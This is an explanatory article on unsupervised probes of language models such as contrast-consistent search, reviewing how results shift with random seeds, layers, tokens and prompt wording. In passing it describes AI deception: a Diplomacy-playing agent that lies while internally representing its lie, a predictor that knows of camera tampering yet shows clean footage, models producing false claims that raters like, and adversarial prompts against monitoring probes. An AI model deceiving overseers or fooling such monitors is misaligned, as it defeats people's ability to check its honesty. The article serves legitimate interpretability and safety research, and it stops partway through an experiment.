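# How sensitive unsupervised probes of language models are to small changes, and what that means for safety analysis

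## What is an unsupervised probe, and why do safety researchers want one?

An unsupervised probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal state without supplying the right answers. They hope it will show which statements the model represents as true, even when the model's output is false or no human can check it. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known such probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and reported that it was fairly robust, particularly to the wording of questions. Later experiments found that CCS and similar probes can change considerably when researchers alter details that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting values for training or a stray word in the text.

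### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

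Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network do. Most probes since then have used labels. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, describes the usual arrangement, in which a probe after each layer is trained to predict a property the researcher already knows, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

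Probes trained with labels seem able to detect whether a statement is true. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained a probe on labelled true and false statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about Spanish-English translation. It scored 0.96 on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0.99 on the 70-billion-parameter version. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. That classifier scored 0.50, which is chance. So, at least for simple statements that people can label, the models' activations contain something that tracks truth across topics and that surface wording cannot explain.

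### Why labels may be missing or mistaken

The harder cases are those that people cannot label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. A prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after each sequence. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To forecast that footage correctly, the prediction model must in some sense contain the information that the tampering happens. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting that information out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, called the problem "central to alignment".

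The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions about the scene, on easy cases where humans know what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the prediction model's internal representation of events into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so the labels cannot distinguish them. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not.

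Language models raise a more ordinary version of this problem. People often write false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text may be false. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives this as the basic reason not to rely on a model's statements. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that further training on human judgements can lead models to copy human errors or to produce false claims that raters like. Burns and colleagues add that a model might deceive deliberately. For example, an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which lying helps players win, might learn to lie convincingly while still representing internally that it is lying.

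A probe trained on human labels reads a model's activations instead of its output, but the labels still record what people believe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what the *model* knows. An unsupervised probe doesn't need one. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, make the narrower point that such a probe does not assume that the model's truth values agree with human-authored labels. This is an advantage, but it leaves open what the probe finds.

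### How contrast-consistent search works

Without labels, a probe needs another way to distinguish truth from the other features in a model's activations. Burns and colleagues used the logical constraint that a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer, so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to one. They expected few other features in a language model to behave this way.

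CCS starts with contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". For a film review, the two endings might be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which is which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records an activation for each, usually at the last token.

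The two activations differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Normalisation is meant to remove this. The researcher averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts with their own average. (Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but found this less essential.)

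A made-up example where each activation is a single number shows the effect. Ending a text with "Yes" adds 10 to that number and ending it with "No" subtracts 10. If the text is true, that adds 1, and if it is false, that subtracts 1. The example uses two questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no.

| Correct answer | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text, normalised | "No" text, normalised |
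|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | −11 | +1 | −1 |
| No | 9 | −9 | −1 | +1 |

The averages are 10 and −10, and subtracting them leaves only truth. This assumes that the correct answer varies between questions. If it were always "Yes", every "Yes" text would sit at 11 and every "No" text at −11, and the subtraction would remove truth along with the ending. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, but real data may be imbalanced, and Canavan and colleagues list imbalance among their three challenges for methods of this type.

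Next comes the probe itself. It projects a normalised activation onto a direction, adds a constant and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all the pairs:

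consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to one, so it is zero even for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss rules out that probe because it is small only when at least one output is near zero. Used alone, the confidence loss would also allow a useless probe, one that outputs zero for every text.

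| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first row shows the kind of answer the method is meant to find, one that is confident and nearly consistent. The second row shows that a probe that must give every text the same output has the lowest loss at 0.4, slightly lower than at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues trace this to the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Later work often uses their version, which removes this bias by taking the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

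The confidence loss seems to do more than block the useless solution. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with one loss or the other removed. On IMDB film reviews, the full method averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 81% using only the confidence loss and 60% using only the consistency loss. These results fit poorly with the original motivation, which was that consistency identifies truth. Farquhar and colleagues had already proved that the combined loss does not single out truth either.

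After training, CCS answers a question by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ from one half and 1 − p⁻ from the other. In the first row of the table, these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the average is 0.85. CCS puts questions with an average above 0.5 in one group and those below 0.5 in the other. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps this average to reduce bias from uneven phrasing in the two halves.

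### The sign problem

The last row of the loss table swaps the two outputs of the first row, and the total does not change. A probe that gives high numbers to true texts can therefore do as well in training as one that gives high numbers to false texts. CCS sorts questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "Yes". This is called the sign ambiguity, and every method in this family has it.

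Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which of the probe's two directions means "true", scoring both and keeping the more accurate one. Farquhar and colleagues did the same and call this step truth-disambiguation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also reports the better of the two directions, and Canavan and colleagues choose the direction with the higher AUROC, a measure of how well the scores rank true statements above false ones. This is reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but it means that a reported accuracy can never fall below 50% and that a probe that guesses at random will on average score a little above 50%. The published results also depend on one bit of supervision, which a user with no labels would have to get from another source.

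Burns and colleagues sketched a way to use the model to tell which group is the true one. Suppose two statements land in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that the "and" statement lands in should be the false one. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements and the groups separate true statements from false ones. They presented the method as possible in principle and used labels in their evaluations.

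### Two simpler methods

Contrast pairs can also be used without CCS, by subtracting the normalised activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. In the made-up example above, this gives +2 for the question whose answer is yes and −2 for the other. If normalisation has worked, truth should be the main thing left in these differences, and any standard method for finding structure in data might detect it.

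CRC-TPC, short for contrastive representation clustering by top principal component, uses principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the differences vary most. It then divides the questions by which side of zero their differences fall on along that direction. Unlike CCS, it has no loss for consistency or confidence and no random starting weights.

K-means, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on the same differences, sorts them into two clusters. It starts with two random centres, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. As with CCS, neither method determines the sign.

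These methods matter because they are nearly as accurate as CCS. In the 2022 experiments, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. Farquhar and colleagues, following an observation by Scott Emmons, read this as a sign that contrast pairs account for much of the accuracy and that the consistency loss may not be very important. Burns and colleagues had concluded more optimistically from the same numbers that truth is a salient feature and therefore easy to find. Both readings fit the data, and they lead to different predictions only when something other than truth varies more than truth does.

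### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small or old by present standards: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. For each dataset, they used about nine prompts that phrased the task differently.

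Their main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, in which the researcher asks the model the question directly and takes the answer with the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time. They used logistic regression trained with labels as a ceiling. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

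| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Logistic regression (labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 65.7 (4.9) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 77.0 (4.9) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 60.8 (3.2) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 68.3 (4.6) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 78.8 (3.0) | 89.8 (1.9) |
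| Mean | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 70.1 (4.1) | 83.7 (2.4) |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS beats zero-shot prompting by 4 points on average, and its accuracy varies about half as much from prompt to prompt. Most of the gain comes from T5, which improves by 12.7 points, while the other four models improve by a little under 2 points on average. CCS also trails the labelled ceiling by 12.5 points, so it misses a lot of the truth-related information in the activations.

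The halved spread across prompts is the robustness claim that bears most directly on sensitivity, but it applies only to wordings used in training. Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all the prompts for a dataset together, normalising each prompt separately. The spread therefore measures how evenly a single probe performs across those wordings, not how a probe trained on only one of them would perform. Burns and colleagues also trained every CCS probe ten times from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss. This is sensible and uses no labels, but it means readers can't see how much the ten runs differed. Farquhar and colleagues instead reported results for all 50 of their random starts.

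A second robustness claim comes from a test in which Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a list of absurd questions and answers, stating for example that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected a model to imitate the pattern and answer the next question wrongly, even if it internally represented the correct answer. The prefix had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

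This is encouraging, but it rests on one model, and Burns and colleagues reported the main reason for doubt. A prefix with *correct* answers had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the text and had little to do with imitating false answers. The robust figures also come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When they trained CCS on activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop close to that of the model's own answers. They took this as evidence that CCS can draw on parts of the network less tied to the output, but it equally shows that the choice of layer determined whether the probe looked robust.

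"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also claims that CCS finds a representation of truth that is common to many tasks. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The paper acknowledges that the method can only work if the model actively evaluates whether a text is true, which may not always happen, and that none of the experiments involved a model that was trying to deceive.

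CCS is no longer the strongest label-free method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares it with internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. The newer method scored 77% against 67% for CCS on grade-school mathematics problems, and 91% against 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers still use CCS and principal component analysis as baselines, and Canavan and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 models in 2026.

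### Four kinds of change

Whether a probe is "sensitive" depends on what the researcher changes. The smallest change is to train the probe again with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights, while keeping the texts, activations and loss the same. If two runs reach similar losses but sort the questions differently, the loss has more than one good solution, and the random starting weights determine which one the probe finds.

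Changing the layer or token gives the probe different activations from the same texts. Some variation in the results is not a flaw in the probe, because a model may represent a feature in some places and not in others. Labelled probes also vary for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 labelled contrast pairs per probe to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as real use. At the last token, the probe for one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest. A researcher with labels can see this and try another layer or token, but a researcher without them has no accuracy score to show which layer to trust.

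A researcher can change the probe's training texts by rewording the prompt, adding an irrelevant phrase or swapping the dataset. A new probe trained on the changed texts may learn an entirely different direction. The misleading-prefix test is most likely an example of this kind of change, since Burns and colleagues report it in the same setting as their main results, where they trained a probe for each dataset.

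The remaining case is a frozen probe, which the researcher trains once and then applies unchanged to new texts. Because the probe's direction is fixed, any loss of accuracy comes from how the new texts shift the model's activations relative to it. Safety monitoring would mostly use frozen probes, and later researchers have attacked them with adversarial prompts. The probes in the 2022 transfer results were nearly frozen. Burns and colleagues kept the trained direction but normalised each new dataset with its own averages, which requires a whole batch of new contrast pairs before the probe can classify the first one.

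## How much do results change with the random start, the layer and the token?

Even with fixed texts, a researcher fitting a probe without labels has to pick a seed, a layer and a token. The seed hardly matters on datasets where CCS is very accurate, but on harder ones the probe can work with one seed and fail with another. Even on easy datasets, reading the activation one token later can reduce CRC-TPC's accuracy from near-perfect to chance.

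### Probes that nobody trained

In 2023, Fabien Roger reran CCS on two of the six original models: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 tuned to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict the next token. He kept only the datasets on which a labelled linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy at the last layer, so missing information could not explain a failure of CCS. He used 10 seeds throughout.

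In his simplest test, he drew the random starting weights that CCS uses and scored the resulting probe without training it. On some easy datasets, these untrained probes averaged about 75%.

The sign problem explains only a little of this. On a test set of 400 questions, a probe that guessed each answer independently would average about 52% when scored in the better of its two directions. The rest must come from the activations. In a space of a thousand or more dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it separates true texts from false ones only if the gap between them is large compared with everything else that varies. A random probe's accuracy is therefore a rough measure of how prominent truth is in a given dataset and model.

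Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, interpreted the result in much the same way in his reply. He found it unsurprising for UnifiedQA and for the easiest datasets, such as IMDB, but doubted that it would hold for most models. He also disputed Roger's remark that CCS doesn't beat random probes by a huge margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. That objection is fair, though Burns agreed that 50% is the wrong baseline. A CCS accuracy of 78%, which looks respectable against 50%, is only three points above a baseline of 75%.

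Later researchers adopted the random baseline. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) cites Roger's finding as the reason for scoring ten million random probes. It fixes each probe's sign on one dataset and scores it on another, which gives a distribution to compare a trained probe with. Canavan and colleagues also include a random probe among their baselines on Llama 3.1.

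### Twenty perpendicular probes

If so many directions carry some information about truth, CCS may have many good solutions. Roger tested this with a procedure Nora Belrose had suggested. He trained CCS as usual, then trained it again, requiring the new direction to be perpendicular (orthogonal) to the first so that the new probe could not use the quantity the first had measured. Each later probe had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

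He continued for 20 rounds. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over those rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% for the original probe to 91% for the next.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose true texts lie near (1, 1) and false texts near (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number sorts every text correctly, and so does a probe that uses only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular. Real activations contain many more numbers, which leaves far more room for different probes to give the same results.

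Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that identifying the one that matches the model's "beliefs" would take a lot of extra information. Combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are about a million combinations, and choosing among them takes 20 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing a direction's sign.

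Burns wasn't persuaded that the differences between the directions matter. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many planes will pass between them, and all of them may sort the statements identically. Such probes would be equivalent for his purposes.

Simple arithmetic supports him on the questions that Roger tested. Two yes-or-no classifiers disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of questions. But those questions all had known answers, and researchers hope to use unsupervised probes on questions that nobody can label. In the example above, the two probes agree on every text near (1, 1) or (−1, −1) but give opposite answers for a new text at (1, −1). The main question is whether real models produce many activations like the one at (1, −1), and the 2023 exchange did not settle it.

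In a further experiment, Roger computed the difference between the average activations of the true texts and those of the false texts, then removed that single direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a hint that there is functionally just one truth feature.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. In the two-number example, the difference between the averages is (2, 2). Removing that direction leaves only the gap between the two numbers, which is about zero for both true and false texts. This one removal makes both numbers useless for telling true texts from false ones, even if the model computes them separately and for different reasons. A commenter on Roger's results made the same point with simulated data. Finding this direction also requires labels.

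### Does a new seed give a new probe?

Roger trained CCS 10 times on a single dataset with different seeds and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Although many good directions exist, the runs found roughly the same one each time, at least where accuracy was high. Accuracy was high on UnifiedQA's datasets and, for GPT-J, on IMDB.

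Roger counted a similarity of 0.4 as already quite large, and it is far above chance. UnifiedQA's activations contain 1,024 numbers and GPT-J's contain 4,096, so two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. Still, a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, so directions found from different seeds with that similarity share a common component but differ in much else.

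Roger also checked whether the trained probes had a low CCS loss on test questions, and often they did not. The loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is what a useless probe gets by outputting 0.4 for every text. Many probes had overfitted their training data and classified both halves of a test pair as true, or both as false. If a probe outputs 0.95 for the "Yes" text and 0.90 for the "No" text, for example, its loss on that pair is very high, at 1.53. But CCS averages 0.95 and 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 to get 0.525, so it answers "Yes", which may well be correct.

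Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss. He also thought the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method, because a researcher can include the questions of interest in the training set. That works for a fixed batch of questions, but not for a frozen probe that monitors new text. Without labels, a researcher can measure the loss but not the accuracy. If accurate probes can have very high losses on new questions, a high loss doesn't show that a probe has failed. Farquhar and colleagues had also shown that a probe can reach a low loss without finding truth.

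Roger used datasets that the models could solve. Schouten and Bloem also included harder ones. They trained CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, with 30 seeds for each of nine datasets, and read the activation either at the answer (such as "positive") or at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

| Dataset | Answer: mean | Answer: lowest / median / highest | Full stop: mean | Full stop: lowest / median / highest |
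|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 (0) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 (0) | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 (0) | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 (1) | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 (0) | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 (0) | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 (0) | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 (0) | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 (0) | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 (7) | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 (10) | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 (16) | 48 / 93 / 94 |
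| SNLI | 71 (14) | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 (6) | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 59 (6) | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 (2) | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 (6) | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 (7) | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The seed makes almost no difference on simple factual statements and product reviews, which agrees with Roger. It matters more on the inference datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averages 71%, but single runs range from 49%, about chance, to 90%. These runs use the same model, texts, layer and token, and differ only in the seed.

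A mean accuracy of 71% could come from 30 mediocre probes, or from 18 probes at 86% and 12 at 49%. In the second case, a researcher has either a fairly good probe or a useless one and, without labels, can't tell which. The median of 86% suggests that SNLI is closer to this second case. EntailmentBank, probed at the full stop, looks similar, with a median of 93% and a worst run of 48%.

Accuracy also becomes weaker evidence of agreement between probes as it falls. Two probes that each score 99% on the cities data can disagree on at most 2% of the statements, whatever their directions, but two that each score 71% on SNLI could disagree on as many as 58%. Burns's argument that different directions may amount to the same classifier therefore holds for the top rows of the table, but the accuracies in the bottom rows give it little support.

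The means and the ranges seem to come from separate batches of runs, because the mean on EntailmentBank's answer token is 79%, below the lowest run's score of 84%. At the IMDB full stop, one batch has a standard deviation of 7 points, while scores in the other range only from 87% to 89%. If the batches differed only in their seeds, even 30 runs may not include a bad one.

Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This should help when bad runs are stuck at a high loss, but it can't help when a run reaches a low loss by tracking something other than truth. The problem is much smaller for labelled probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training each type of probe with 100 seeds and choosing the seed with the lowest loss on validation data. This lowered the test loss by only 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. Individual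 seeds could still vary substantially, but the researchers could use labelled validation data to spot the bad ones.

### Reading one token later

CRC-TPC has no random start, so it gives the same answer every time, but that doesn't make it stable. Schouten and Bloem ran it at both tokens on the same nine datasets and also scored the next four principal components, which are all perpendicular to one another.

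| Dataset | Top component, answer | Top component, full stop | Best of the next four, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 99 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | 92 (second) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98 | 99 | 61 (fifth) |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 87 | 53 (fifth) |
| EntailmentBank | 82 | 86 | 61 (third) |
| SNLI | 77 | 81 | 67 (second) |
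| COPA | 54 | 49 | 65 (fifth) |
| RTE | 49 | 58 | 66 (second) |

On the cities data, CRC-TPC's score falls from 99% to 51% when it is applied at the full stop instead of the answer. The information is still present at the full stop, since the second component scores 97% there and CCS scores 98% or 99%. CRC-TPC picks whatever varies most, and at the full stop something unrelated to truth varies more than truth does. The same happens on comparisons and Amazon reviews, while scores on four other datasets stay level or improve slightly.

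A researcher would need labels to notice the failure and switch to the second component. Otherwise, all five components are just directions that split the statements into two groups, and the correct one is second for cities and fourth for comparisons. CRC-TPC's mean across the nine datasets falls from 82% at the answer to 69% at the full stop, but this average again hides how uneven the drop is. Three datasets lose 41 to 48 points, and the rest lose little.

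Reading the last token, which in these texts is the full stop, doesn't prevent this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual argument for reading it: in a model where each token can draw only on earlier ones, the final position has gathered information from the whole text. That is a good reason to expect truth to be represented somewhere in the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that truth will be the most prominent feature there.

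However, Burns and colleagues tried a prompt for Amazon reviews that put the label before the review, and still read the activation at the end. CCS scored 93.7%, about the same as with the ordinary prompts. The model was DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, so the result may not carry over to models such as Llama or GPT-J.

Roger's experiments suggest that the accuracy of CCS can depend on which token's activations it reads. He added a short suffix after the answer, which moves the reading point later and, in GPT-J, leaves the earlier activations unchanged. Adding a full stop made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sharply reduced accuracy in some cases when he read the last layer. Results on UnifiedQA were unaffected. Logistic regression trained with labels stayed accurate on GPT-J even with the suffix, so the information about truth was still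 present and CCS failed to find it.

### Choosing a layer without labels

The suffix did less damage when Roger read GPT-J eight layers before the end than when he read the last layer. Without a distracting suffix, the two layers had performed about equally well. He speculated that GPT-J builds up abstract features in its middle layers and then discards whatever it doesn't need for predicting the next token. The truth of the answer helps to predict the token after "The answer is", but the token after "Mark for this question:" is a mark, so the last layer would hold other information. Roger admitted that this doesn't explain why logistic regression still works at the last layer.

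In the original CCS experiments, Burns and colleagues tested every second layer and also found that middle layers did better than the last one for T5 and UnifiedQA. They used the last layer for their main results for simplicity. Burns saw Roger's suffix result as similar to the team's earlier findings with misleading prompts. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang investigated why CCS does poorly on models like GPT-J and reported some improvement. Poor results on such models therefore partly reflect how researchers apply the method.

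Results aren't always so sensitive to the choice of layer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that factuality became reliably readable only around layers 24 to 26 of the model it studied, and that its main results were fairly stable from there on. In a case like that, a researcher only needs to choose a layer past the threshold. But the study used a validation set of factual questions with known answers to find that threshold.

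Researchers without labels have few ways to choose a layer. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, Burns and colleagues compared the last layer of each and used the one that generally gave the lower CCS loss. They chose the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. This was fortunate for UnifiedQA, because only the encoder's accuracy held up under the misleading prefix. On ordinary prompts, the accuracy of the two differed by about a point, so even a researcher with labels for those prompts would have seen little reason to prefer either.

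In 2026, Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS performed best on an unmodified set of grade-school mathematics problems, then used that layer for CCS, principal component analysis and the random probe. Using the same layer keeps the comparison between methods fair. However, they used correct answers to choose both the layer and the sign before scoring these nominally unsupervised probes.

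## What happens when the training texts are changed slightly?

After choosing a seed, a layer and a token, a researcher still has to decide how to word the texts. In the best-known experiment on this choice, researchers added one of two random words to the end of each film review. Methods that had sorted the reviews by sentiment then sorted them by the random word.

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published that experiment and three others in December 2023. Each compares an ordinary prompt with an altered one. They fitted CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means separately to each version, with 50 seeds per method, so any difference in the results comes from the text. They also scored random probes as a floor and logistic regression trained with labels as a ceiling.

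They used three models: DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. The main results come from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers.

### A random word

The ordinary prompt contains a film review from IMDB and ends with a label for its sentiment, "positive" or "negative". For the altered version, Farquhar and colleagues split the reviews at random into two equal groups. They added "Banana" to the end of every text in one group and "Shed" to the end of every text in the other. Both halves of a contrast pair get the same word, so the word doesn't indicate which half is true.

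All three methods classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, with the altered prompt. Instead, CRC-TPC and k-means were now good at separating "Banana" texts from "Shed" texts. The CCS runs, which differed only in their random seed, fell into two groups, and a substantial number of them separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

It is odd that the random word has any effect. If "Banana" added the same amount to both activations in a pair, subtracting one from the other would cancel it. The pattern CRC-TPC and k-means found in the differences must therefore depend on the combination of the word and the answer.

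The model still represented the sentiment of the reviews. Logistic regression could still classify them by sentiment, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, where a classifier with thousands of weights can do well by memorising. Their plot of the first three principal components is better evidence. The texts form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster, and positive and negative reviews also separate, though less clearly.

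However, the probe reads the last token, so adding a random word also changes where it reads, from the answer to that word. Roger had already found that a suffix could damage CCS on GPT-J even when every text had the same one. Some of the lost accuracy on sentiment may therefore come from this shift, and a control with "Banana" on every text would show how much. The shift can't explain why the probes became so good at telling the two words apart.

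### A stated opinion

The second experiment avoids this problem because the text still ends with the answer. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review they inserted her opinion, choosing "positive" or "negative" at random. The text then asks "What do you think?" and ends with an answer beginning "I think it is".

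On Chinchilla, all three methods produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Her opinion is random and matches the review half the time, so a probe that always agrees with her scores 50% on sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem at every other layer of Chinchilla they tested.

This time, the CCS runs all agreed instead of splitting into two groups, but they agreed on the wrong feature. A researcher without labels might reasonably check a probe by training it with several seeds and comparing the results, and here that check would have been falsely reassuring.

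Farquhar and colleagues note in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word for the final answer. Both use the same two words, so there are four combinations. If the probes had instead found a representation of what Alice believes, that would be bad news for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe could find many belief-like features in a model that can represent many people's beliefs.

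| Alice's opinion | Text that ends in "positive" | Text that ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Words match | Words differ |
| Negative | Words differ | Words match |

Suppose a probe gives a high output when the proposed answer is the same word as Alice's stated opinion, and a low output when the words differ. Its two outputs for each pair add up to one, as the CCS loss requires. Normalisation doesn't remove this feature, because the words match in half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones. The probe's answer would always equal Alice's opinion, even if the model had no representation of Alice. The experiment can't show whether the probe detects matching words or a representation of Alice's opinion, but in both cases the probe no longer tracks the review.

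Nothing in an unsupervised method specifies which question the researcher wants answered. Here the researcher wanted to know about the review, but a defender of CCS could argue that the altered prompt changes the question. The text has just established that everyone copies Alice, so a speaker who says "I think it is" will presumably repeat her view. If the probe measures how well the answer fits the text, an output that matches Alice's view is correct.

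Character prompts still cause errors in more recent probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight lie-detection probes from earlier work, and many failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt. Because they tested existing probes, the results don't show what retraining on such texts would do.

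### An implied opinion

In the third experiment, Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. Farquhar and colleagues used DBpedia, a collection of short descriptions in fourteen categories such as company, animal and film. Each prompt gives a description, two possible categories and Alice's choice, preceded by three worked examples. In the ordinary version, Alice answers all three examples correctly. In the altered version, she gets the two about companies wrong, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company".

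The probe then has to classify a new description. Half of the descriptions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to set the probe's sign, so that the results would reveal a probe that was right about everything except companies.

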